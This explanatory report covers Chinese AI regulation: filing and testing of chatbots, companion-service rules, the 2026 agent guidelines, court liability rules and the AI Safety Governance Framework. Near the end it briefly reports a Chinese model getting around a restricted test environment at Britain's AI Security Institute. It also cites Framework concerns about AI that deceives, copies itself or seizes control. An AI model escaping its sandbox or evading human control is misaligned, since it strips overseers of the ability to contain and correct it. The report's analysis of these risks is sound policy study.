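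Many of their suggestions appeared in the July text. Besides loosening the duty on training data, the CAC relaxed the duty on what a model produces. The draft had required output to be true and accurate, while the final text calls for providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. The CAC also dropped the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which would have applied where no other law set a penalty.

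The measures exempt research, so a company can train a model of any size, test it and use it internally without coming under them. This protects laboratories from rules designed for consumer products, but the measures also do not cover anything a model might do before release.

Consultation on the anthropomorphic rules led officials to tighten some provisions and loosen others. The December 2025 draft would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training models on that user's conversations. Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that officials would soften or remove this requirement, because almost all the companies relied on such data. The final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). It also covers only "ongoing"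 emotional interaction, and excludes customer service, work assistants, education and research tools.

The final text is stricter for children. The draft would have let minors use emotional companionship services with a guardian's permission. The final rules ban virtual partners and family members for users under 18, and require parental consent for other human-like services for users under 14. The final text also restores fines. Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can impose 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

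Adults can still have AI companions, but providers must not design them to replace real relationships or encourage dependence. After two hours of continuous use, the service must show a reminder. If it detects that a user may be about to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had also required a human to take over the conversation, which Singer and Sheehan considered logistically complicated. They also cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger's sudden arrival in a seemingly private conversation could make matters worse.

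The largest companies responded by removing features that the rules did not ban. Tencent shut down user-built characters in its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that they would do the same in Doubao and Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, one of the three products the CAC had criticized in April.

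Just Security attributes the uneven response partly to the vague phrase "sustained emotional interaction", which leaves providers to judge much of what it covers. Smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to companies with weaker safeguards. A technical standard could make the boundary clearer. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, has proposed treating a conversation as emotional if it meets two of three tests: the system is actively recognizing emotions, what it detects affects its answers, and it responds in a structured, empathetic style.

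### Sandboxes and room for error

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under supervision before offering it widely. In some countries it also gives them temporary legal relief. Under the EU AI Act, for example, participants who follow the sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines under that law.

The draft anthropomorphic rules used sandboxes mainly for testing. National regulators would have to set up sandbox platforms and encourage companies to use them for safety tests and new technology, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened consultation on draft interim measures*. After the final rules took effect in July 2026, the deputy director of a standards institute urged providers to test their services on such platforms (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI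 Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). Such a sandbox can reveal that a chatbot handles a suicidal user badly, but it is less suited to detecting dependence, which may develop over months of private use.

TC260's Framework is similarly tolerant of the technology as a whole. Its 2024 version calls for an "inclusive" approach to AI research and use, and for timely action against risks to national security, the public interest or individual rights. In practice this means letting companies make some mistakes and correcting them quickly. The Framework's principle does not specify which mistakes would be too serious to allow even once.

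### Learning, or responding to competition?

The Carnegie paper argues that China's leaders loosen control over AI to promote growth when they think the country is technologically behind, and tighten it when they feel strong. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

From 2017 to early 2020 China wanted to catch up, so it invested heavily and regulated little. Between 2020 and late 2022 China was confident, as its companies dominated the world market for facial recognition and its economy rebounded from the pandemic. During this period Beijing cracked down on technology companies and issued the first AI rules. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, soon after the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Growth was weak, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Beijing issued the softer generative AI measures the following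 month.

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, brought Chinese AI close to the American frontier again. The paper cites two early signs of renewed control: the labelling rules and reports that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports. But for the first time in the period the two pressures conflicted, because Chinese AI looked strong while the economy remained weak. The paper leaves open which would matter more.

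This explanation fits the changes to the generative AI draft well, as well as what happened to the data-consent rule in 2026. Both times, officials gave way on requirements that would have slowed Chinese developers. The labelling rules are weaker evidence. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* notes that the CAC published the draft rules in September 2024, four months before R1 appeared, when China was supposedly still loosening its rules. Renewed confidence may have affected the final version or its enforcement, but it can't explain why officials proposed the rules.

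Even in the looser period, the 2023 measures gave chatbot providers duties they had not had a year earlier, though the measures were milder than their draft. A model of alternating loosening and tightening can obscure how the total number of duties has grown throughout.

There is good evidence that officials are learning how to write rules. They reused the algorithm registry, issued the labelling standard together with the measures, and tested the labels with companies first. They also study other countries. Singer and Sheehan suggest that similarities between the Chinese draft and California's 2025 law on companion chatbots may not be a coincidence. Some of the loosening may also reflect learning. The Carnegie paper suggests that officials may have realized that a chatbot's politically unwelcome answer to one person threatens Party control less than a social media post that millions can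 read.

It is harder to show that regulators learn whether their rules work. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) studied a large set of Chinese policy pilots and found that political incentives affect what the government learns from them. According to a summary of the paper, test sites tend to be more economically developed than other places, and local politicians put in extra effort and resources that the rest of the country cannot match. The central government does not fully correct for either problem. National AI rules do not depend on which cities are chosen as test sites, but tests with leading internet platforms could mislead regulators in the same way, because smaller companies have less money and expertise.

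Competition therefore seems to explain much of how heavy a burden officials place on companies, while learning better explains how the rules are designed. There is little evidence on results. Yu reports that major AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and that 60% of users surveyed found the labels helpful. Neither figure shows whether fake content now deceives fewer people.

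## What must a company do before it offers an AI service to the public?

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to release it as a chatbot app. So far it has had no duties under the 2023 generative AI measures, which exempt research that does not reach the public. To launch legally, it must assess the service's safety, file its algorithm with the authorities and complete a separate generative AI filing, during which officials test the chatbot themselves. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, the process usually takes two to five months, though cases vary a lot.

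### Which services have to file

Every generative AI service offered to the mainland public must follow the general rules in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). As written, Article 17 imposes the duty to file only on services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that could influence what people think or bring them together to act.

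The phrase is older than today's chatbots. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), a translation by a Stanford University project, gives the CAC's definition, which covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and any other service that offers a channel for public opinion or could incite the public "to engage in specific activities". A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit this definition neatly, but regulators read it broadly. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the filing system covers all typical chatbots and image generators, whether people use them in a chat window or through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model).

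The filing requirement does not depend on a model's computing power or capability. A company needs a filing number for a weak chatbot that anyone can download, but not for a much stronger model that only its own engineers use.

The word "public" is harder to apply because the measures do not define it. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) advises that selling only to businesses does not automatically exempt a company from the rules. If a business customer uses the model to answer questions from the general public, as in a customer service tool, regulators are still likely to treat it as a public service. A test version can also count once it has enough users, so the Guangzhou company would still have to file if it released its app as a beta to a million people.

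The measures exempt internal use, non-public research, including military research, and services that a Chinese company offers only abroad. They apply to foreign companies that serve people in mainland China. If a foreign company's service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice can mean blocking access.

### From finished model to filing number

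The 2018 rules also set out a basic security assessment, which the company can do itself or hire a third party to do. The assessment covers whether the company has enough moderators, verifies users' real identities, keeps adequate logs, and can assist the police and state security agencies. It also covers the "risk of losing control over social mobilization", a concern about people organizing rather than AI escaping human direction. Before launch, the company sends its report to the local cyberspace office and the police, who review it on paper and can inspect the company if they think it necessary.

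The algorithm filing dates from the rules on recommendation algorithms, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina, 2022). Within ten working days of starting a service, a company must submit its name, the type and use of the algorithm, a self-assessment and a description for publication. If the documents are complete, officials must issue a filing number within 30 working days. The rules do not allow them to refuse a complete application because they dislike the algorithm. ChinaTalk calls this filing largely a formality.

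The generative AI filing is much harder, although the 2023 measures never mention it as a separate procedure. Guangzhou's municipal guide to AI filings explains how it works. The company first contacts the provincial cyberspace office, obtains a form and carries out its own assessment. It then submits:

- the completed form and the safety assessment report;
- the user agreement and privacy policy;
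- the rules it gives to annotators, the workers who label training data;
- its list of blocked keywords and its test questions;
- test accounts for officials, some with the company's extra moderation switched on and some without it.

The two kinds of account let officials see how the model behaves by itself and how much the company relies on filters to catch bad answers.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the chatbot. If the chatbot fails, the company revises its paperwork or adjusts the model, then applies again. If it passes, the provincial office sends the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A company that fails there must restart the filing, and one that passes receives a number, which the CAC publishes.

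Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, as ChinaTalk notes, cites lawyers who say that many firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan says regulators began treating registration more like licensing. The Guangzhou procedure supports Sheehan for companies with their own models, because they get no number until officials at two levels are satisfied. Angela Zhang's description better fits apps built on a model that another company has already filed.

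### What the tests measure

Two documents set out the details of the safety assessment. The first was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the companies being assessed helped write the requirements.

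Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. The company has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk, and update it at least once a month.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
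| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation or health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

In the smallest permitted bank, the company can therefore choose the subjects of the other 870 questions.

The company must first test its training data. Besides applying the 5% limit on illegal or harmful material to each source, it must check the data it has collected. People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The 2024 document applied these checks to the training data as a whole. The 2025 standard applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, so a company can no longer offset a bad set of images with a large amount of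 clean text.

Next, the company tests the model's answers twice, once with human reviewers and once with software. Each test uses at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the company's question bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

The 90% pass rate applies to what the model produces before any other processing, which partly explains why it seems lenient for a system known for strict censorship. A company can add filters that block many of the bad answers before users see them. However, the standard sets no pass rate for the filtered answers.

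The company must also test what the model refuses to answer. It draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It draws another 300 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second set must come from a bank with questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age and health. A chatbot that declines to discuss Chinese politics at all would risk failing, so it has to give answers that officials find acceptable.

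A model can have a high overall pass rate despite serious weaknesses, because no single risk has its own pass mark. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 20 on privacy, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model that got all ten wrong would lose only one percentage point.

Test results can also depend on wording. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite experiments in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after small changes in phrasing. They use this to criticize benchmark testing in general, including in Europe and the United States. China's system has the added weakness that companies write their own test questions, although officials also run tests. Woo reports for The Wall Street Journal (*China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*)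 that specialized agencies now help companies pass. This help may make chatbots safer or may mostly teach companies what the examiners look for.

Under the 2024 document, when a company does its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must all sign the report. This makes it harder for executives to say later that they knew nothing about the results.

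### Building on someone else's model

Most companies that want to offer a chatbot don't train a model from scratch. If the Guangzhou company connected its app to a model that another firm had already filed, it would need only a lighter procedure called registration. It would not have to submit a safety assessment report, and it would receive a "launch number" instead of a filing number. Local offices had registered 233 of these apps by June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

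Full filing applies to models that a company has developed, fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) or deployed independently, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which sells help with market entry. A company that runs its own public chatbot on a downloaded open-weight model would therefore have to file, even if it did not change the model.

It is less clear whether the rules cover the developer who published the weights. Neither the 2023 measures nor the 2025 standard contains a rule on publishing weights. The measures regulate those who provide a service, including through an API, and a developer who only uploads files can argue that it provides none. Once the weights are public, the rules apply again only when someone uses the weights to serve the mainland public.

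The 2025 standard covers models that companies install on phones and other devices. The provider must include a filter, keep safety logs and send security updates when the device goes online. These duties depend on the provider still having some connection to the device, which it often lacks when someone has downloaded and altered the model.

The 2024 document was stricter about companies that build on other people's models. It required the underlying model to be on file, which in effect ruled out foreign models that nobody had filed in China. The 2025 standard has no such clause, but Peking University asks on its 2026 registration form for AI projects whether the base model is Chinese or foreign, whether it is open source, and whether anyone has filed it. Applicants can answer "no" to the last question, possibly because the form also covers projects that only researchers or students use,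 so this is weak evidence about what regulators now accept for public services.

### After the launch

Once the company has its number, it can release the app, which must display the number. The Interim Measures then treat the company as a producer of online content, legally responsible for what the chatbot generates. It has to explain who the service is for, sign an agreement with registered users and take steps to stop children from becoming dependent on it. It may not collect unnecessary personal information, and it must respond when people ask to see, correct or delete their data. It also has to label synthetic images and videos.

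If the company finds illegal content, it must stop the chatbot from generating it, remove what is already there, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities. If it finds a user breaking the law through the chatbot, it must act against the user, keep records and report that too. The 2024 document set the threshold for measures such as suspending an account at three illegal or harmful inputs in a row, or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets companies choose the threshold, as long as they tell users.

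Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithm works. This power could be useful for much more than censorship, because outsiders seldom get such information about a commercial model. But the measures do not require the company to report this information regularly, so what inspectors learn depends largely on what they ask.

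Updates are a weak point. Under the 2025 standard, a company should repeat its own safety assessment after an important change to its model, but it does not have to go through official testing again. ChinaTalk found that the public registers list model families and seldom show individual versions. A single "DeepSeek" entry, for example, covers both V3 and the later reasoning model R1. Officials may know more than the registers show, but a chatbot can become much more capable after its filing without any public sign that anyone has tested it again.

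The CAC has begun looking for companies that skip the process. In April 2026 it started a national campaign whose targets included services that had failed to file and companies with poor control of their training data, Legal 500 reports. In June it opened a platform where the public can report violations involving AI.

### Does the system mainly protect the Party?

Critics say these requirements have little to do with safety as most people understand it. Levy and Perl write that China classifies risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, and less by its potential to harm individual rights. The wording of the legal test supports this view. A medical chatbot and a political discussion app can both do harm, but the test is whether a service could influence opinion or mobilize people.

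The behaviour of finished products also supports this view. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, researchers questioned three Chinese chatbots in Chinese, using accounts set to New York. When asked about the legitimacy of one-party rule and the current leadership, the chatbots repeated official rhetoric word for word. The test cannot separate the effect of filing from that of China's other censorship rules, but it shows that companies have learned what is expected of them.

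The phrase "2,000-question ideological test" is misleading because the standard covers more than ideology. Eight of its 31 risks fall under socialist core values, and three of those are plainly political: subverting the state, endangering national security or the national image, and undermining national unity and stability. Others in the group, such as promoting terrorism or obscenity, would also concern regulators in many democracies. Of the 1,130 questions with assigned subjects, at least 150 (13%) concern the three political risks. The whole core-values group accounts for 35%, and discrimination for 40%.

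These shares are only minimums. A company that expects officials to care most about politics could put all 870 unassigned questions into the core-values group, which would then make up almost 64% of the bank. The other tests also give politics more weight. The company must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The list needs none for privacy or commercial harm. The questions that a model should refuse also need to cover only core values and discrimination.

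Chinese regulators test for ordinary harms, but their strongest checks are on speech. The published tests also seem to be only part of the political control. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum number on the three plainly political risks, those questions make up 7.5% of it. A model could fail every one of them and still score above 90% if it did well on the rest. Yet no Chinese company would expect approval for such a model. Officials' own tests and discretion must therefore matter more than the pass rate.

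The criticism that the tests neglect dangerous capabilities is harder to answer. In 2024 TC260 told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the warning. TC260's Framework covers such dangers but is only advisory.

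Some dangerous answers would still count as failures. Instructions for a bomb, for example, could fall under promoting terrorism or endangering other people's health. But the tests check whether answers are acceptable, not what the model is able to do. A model that could break into a computer network, given tools and several hours, could still pass every test in the standard.

Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that the hard part is already in place, because officials have access to models without the extra filters, technical reviewers at two levels, and the power to delay a launch. TC260 could propose a 32nd risk without waiting for a new law. The standard already requires some technical safety checks, such as checking models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

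Regulators are expanding their tests, though so far in a different direction. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a new safety benchmark. It will use automated stress tests and cover fairness, privacy, false answers and attempts to get around safeguards. This should make testing more thorough, but the benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the existing standard, which suggests that it will test for the same risks with better methods.

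A 90% pass rate would make little sense for questions about weapons or cyberattacks, although adding such questions would be easy. A company can correct or apologize for an offensive answer, but even one usable recipe for a biological weapon could be too many. These risks would need their own pass marks and tests longer than a single question and answer. Something other than public release would also have to trigger the testing, because a dangerous model can do harm before it is released.

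## What does "controllable" mean in Chinese AI policy?

The filing tests give the state some control over what a chatbot produces. Chinese officials also use the word "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) for human control, meaning that people can direct and stop an AI system, and for national control, meaning that foreign suppliers cannot cut China off. A system can lack any one of these three kinds of control and still have the other two. For example, an agent that runs entirely on Chinese chips could fail to stop when its user tells it to, and a foreign model could follow its user's instructions perfectly while giving political answers that the CAC forbids.

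### Human control

In June 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for governing AI. In one of them, "safe and controllable", the committee asked developers to make AI systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable over time, and eventually to let others audit and supervise them. The committee treated controllability as an engineering quality, like reliability, and did not specify who would control the systems.

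The same committee was clearer in its Ethical Norms of September 2021. *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025) describes the norms as an effort to integrate ethics into the whole life cycle of AI. Under the norms, people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction whenever they like and halt an AI system at any time, so that AI always stays under human control. Humans remain ultimately responsible, and suppliers should be ready to help others intervene.

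Neither document carries penalties, but officials have since built on both. The April 2026 measures on AI ethics review turn abstract principles into procedures that companies must follow and reviewers can check, according to Duan and colleagues. Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, as The Straits Times reported, that AI should "always remain under human control", which is almost exactly the wording of the 2021 norms.

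### State control

Officials seldom use "controllable" to describe their power over content. They prefer phrases such as "correct orientation" or a "clean and bright" cyberspace. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* calls the latter China's overarching objective. The link between controllability and power over content is easier to see in the opposite term, *shikong* (失控), or "loss of control". In the CAC's 2018 security assessment, it refers to people organizing, while in recent AI documents it often refers to AI that escapes human direction. Readers therefore have to check who or what might escape control, and whose control it would be.

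### National control

This meaning is older than the present AI boom. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to use more "secure and controllable" technology each year, until it made up at least 75% of the total in 2019. Foreign suppliers took this as an instruction to buy Chinese. They and their governments objected, and the regulator suspended the rules in 2015. In 2019 the expert committee used the same Chinese phrase, *anquan kekong*, for transparent and reliable systems.

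Officials often signal national control by adding the word *zizhu* ("independent"), as when Xi called for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software in April 2025. But they don't always use the word. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) uses two other words from the familiar slogan in its goal of a "safe and reliable" supply of key AI technologies by 2027.

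National control can also mean keeping technology in the country. Just over two weeks before the government published its guidelines on AI agents in May 2026, China's office for reviewing foreign investment blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent. The office ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to the policy brief *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

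### Where the meanings run together

Article 25 of the 2015 National Security Law treats national control of technology, such as replacing foreign servers, and state control of information, such as deleting forbidden posts, as parts of the same task. In one sentence, it requires the state to make core technologies, critical infrastructure and important data "secure and controllable" and to prevent and punish cyberattacks and the spread of unlawful and harmful information.

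Human control and state control also appear in the same rules. In 2023 the government issued measures on ethics review in science and technology, with a list of research that needs a second review by outside experts. The list includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health. It also includes algorithms that can mobilize the public or guide its thinking.

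Local governments often repeat the slogan without explaining it. The Chongqing government's AI plan for 2026–2030 (2026) puts "safe and controllable" last in a list of six aims, after innovation, infrastructure and openness, in a sentence that doesn't indicate who should have control. A draft of a related plan by Chongqing's Development and Reform Commission has a chapter on "safe and controllable" AI that covers law, risk prevention and supervision, while research on core technologies has a section in an earlier chapter. At least in that draft, the phrase is mainly about governance rather than buying Chinese products.

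The aims can also conflict. If a user tells an agent to publish banned material, its operator has to override the user. Another conflict arises from the government's "AI+" policy, which supports open-source AI. Companies that have an open-weight model can keep using it if the supplier withdraws it, but nobody can recall the model if it is dangerous.

### The 2026 guidelines on AI agents

Human control became more pressing once AI systems could take actions as well as answer questions. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT announced joint guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, according to The Straits Times, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside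 corrupted data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

An agent that keeps buying the same train ticket illustrates the four abilities. The operator's monitoring detects the second purchase (discovery), and the system pauses the task and asks the user what to do (intervention). If the agent carries on, the operator cuts off its access to the payment account (blocking), then cancels the extra tickets and gets the money back (recovery). If monitoring misses the repeated purchases, the other three steps aren't triggered.

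The guidelines are not legally binding, although the Straits Times writes that they "require" developers to have these abilities. Their full title, given in the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), identifies them as "implementation opinions", which do not bind. Companies still have good reason to comply, since the CAC also decides on their filings. Some of the content may become binding later, because the guidelines encourage mandatory national standards for specific sectors, according to a University of Hong Kong note of May 2026. An AI agent offered to the public that generates text or images must already follow the 2023 generative AI measures, as chatbots do.

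The guidelines are also meant to spread the use of AI agents. According to the Hong Kong note, they name 19 priority uses, including energy, health care, banking and the judiciary. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of the "AI+" plan, which aims for an adoption rate above 90% for smart devices and agents by 2030. If the plan succeeds, almost everyone will have the final say over an agent's decisions, and most of them will have no training in supervising software.

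### Booking a trip

Suppose a user in Chengdu asks an agent to book a return flight to Shanghai and two nights in a hotel for at most 3,000 yuan. The table illustrates a reasonable way to leave the final decision with the user, but it is not an official list.

| Step | Who decides | What the operator should log |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flights and hotels | The agent | The user's instructions and the options found |
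| Hold a room with free cancellation | The agent, within the budget | The offer and its terms |
| Send identity and travel details to the airline | The user, in advance | What the user agreed to share, and with whom |
| Pay | The user, after seeing the dates, price, payee and refund terms | What the screen showed, the confirmation and the payment order |
| Change or cancel at a cost | The user, again | The reason, the cost and the result |

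Some of this is already law. The Personal Information Protection Law treats data on a person's financial accounts and movements as sensitive, so a company normally needs separate consent to use it. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. The E-Commerce Law requires online platforms to keep transaction records for at least three years, and requires users to check the amount and the payee before ordering a payment. None of these provisions requires a record of why an agent chose one flight over another, although a dispute could easily depend on it.

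If the agent books the wrong weekend and the fare is non-refundable, the airline can probably keep the money, because under the E-Commerce Law a contract made through an automated system binds whoever uses that system. The user would have to recover the loss from the agent's operator.

### Who answers for the mistake?

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its 24-article *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*. Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes in AI cases. *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document*, from the Supreme People's Court Monitor, classes the Opinions as a policy document. The Opinions guide judges in applying the Civil Code and other statutes, but they are not a new law.

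Under Article 3, liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. To decide who was at fault and how seriously, judges weigh:

- the setting in which people used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

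The article makes autonomy one factor to weigh in determining a company's duty of care, but does not state that the duty rises as the system becomes more autonomous. The other factors do point in that direction, because a user can foresee and control less when an agent does more by itself.

In the Chengdu case, the screen before payment would probably matter most. If it clearly showed the wrong dates and the user confirmed them, the user's claim would be weak. If the agent paid without asking, or the dates appeared only after several more taps, the operator would look more at fault. If a criminal had planted false information on a website to mislead the agent, a judge would also ask which safeguards the operator could have used.

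Article 7 covers the narrower problem of generated content that damages someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights. The provider becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim sends a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity. This works for a false accusation because the provider can stop its chatbot from repeating it, but a similar rule would do little to help someone whose money an AI agent had already spent.

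Hangzhou's internet court had already used the fault test in a case about a chatbot's false answer. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, in June 2025 a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right and "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer and lost. The court found that the company had taken reasonable care, because it used common technical methods to improve accuracy and warned users about mistakes, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). But in another case, mentioned in People's Court Daily, a court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge against someone.

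A warning that answers may be wrong seems a weaker defence for the operator of a booking agent, because users rely on the agent to act and may lose money before they can check what it did. Users could also sue for breach of contract, but if a court treated the service as an ordinary contract to handle someone's affairs, the Civil Code would make the operator of a free service liable only for losses it caused intentionally or through gross negligence.

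Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译* ("Translating the Rules") that the court applies a different rule, product liability, to AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars. To decide whether a product is defective, judges consider its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had. On this reading, robots would fall into the same group. Someone injured by a household robot would have to prove a defect but not carelessness, so their claim could be easier to win than one over a software agent that had emptied their bank account.

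Under the Product Quality Law, manufacturers are not liable if the defect did not exist when they put the product on the market, or if the science of the time could not have revealed it. A manufacturer might use either defence if a robot learned a dangerous behaviour in its owner's home.

The court also links liability to control in other fields. Li Jian, a senior judge, told reporters that in copyright cases a party's liability should match its duty of care and its ability to control the AI. Someone who gives away open-source code modules and publicly explains their functions and safety risks can avoid all liability. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told CCTV News (2026) that this makes sense because developers cannot control what others do with free code. This is fair to developers, but it leaves an injured person to find whoever used the code.

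Shen also welcomes the fault standard because companies will not have to fear liability for every error. But when an agent causes a loss and nobody was careless, the victim usually bears it. People's Court Daily reports that members of the court's adjudication committee wanted judges to restrain companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. How far the opinion does this will depend on how much care judges expect from companies.

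### When people have control only on paper

Giving users the final decision helps only if they consider each request before answering it. People who see the same request many times a day tend to stop reading it. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. This was partly because many of the alerts were irrelevant. An AI travel agent that asks for approval at every step could have the same effect. Users are more likely to read its requests if it asks only before spending money or sharing personal data.

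Routine confirmation also affects liability, because every tap on "confirm" gives the operator evidence that the user was in control, even if the user read nothing. Companies may therefore add confirmation screens that protect them in court but do little to prevent mistakes. Judges could discourage this by asking whether the screen gave the user a real chance to notice the error.

In an extreme version of this problem, some driver-assistance systems in China have switched off about a second before a crash and told the driver to take over, according to National Business Daily. A human was then nominally in control at the moment of impact. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court confirmed in a guiding criminal case that a person who turns on driver assistance is still the driver.

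The September opinion does more to hold manufacturers responsible. If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver together cause a crash, victims can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. The court can also order whoever holds the car's data to hand over complete records of the crash. Legislators are considering a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Standing Committee first reviewed in August. It would go further for cars that really drive themselves, making the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system was driving.

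An off switch has similar limits, because it works only if someone notices the problem in time and the system responds. An agent can finish a purchase in seconds while its user is asleep, and turning it off afterwards does not bring the money back. A stop command may also fail to reach tasks that the agent has already passed to other programs. Operators also cannot assume that a capable model will stay within the limits they set. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a restricted test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

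Limits outside the agent are more dependable because they work even when nobody is paying attention. If the user in Chengdu gives the agent a payment account with only 3,000 yuan and no credit, the agent cannot spend more than that, even if the user confirms everything without reading and the off switch fails.

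## How does Chinese policy treat loss of control and other catastrophic risks?

Chinese policy documents consider catastrophic risks, including AI that nobody can stop and AI that helps terrorists build weapons. The most detailed is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Many of China's leading experts have contributed to it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, list influential government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0. The Framework is advisory, so it is a better guide to what these experts worry about than to what companies have to do.

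### Three editions

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three |
| Loss of control | A future possibility, last among the "ethical risks" | A governing principle; a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence | Misbehaviour already seen in tests; self-improving AI |
| Grading | A proposal to grade AI systems | Five levels of risk and three factors | The same three factors |
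| Main additions | | Weapons knowledge inside models, open-weight models, effects on jobs | Agents, embodied AI, autonomous cyberattacks |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It does not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. But it proposes only two technical measures for the whole group of ethical risks, and neither would do much about a system that was copying itself onto other computers. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and the other is to give AI systems in key sectors emergency controls.

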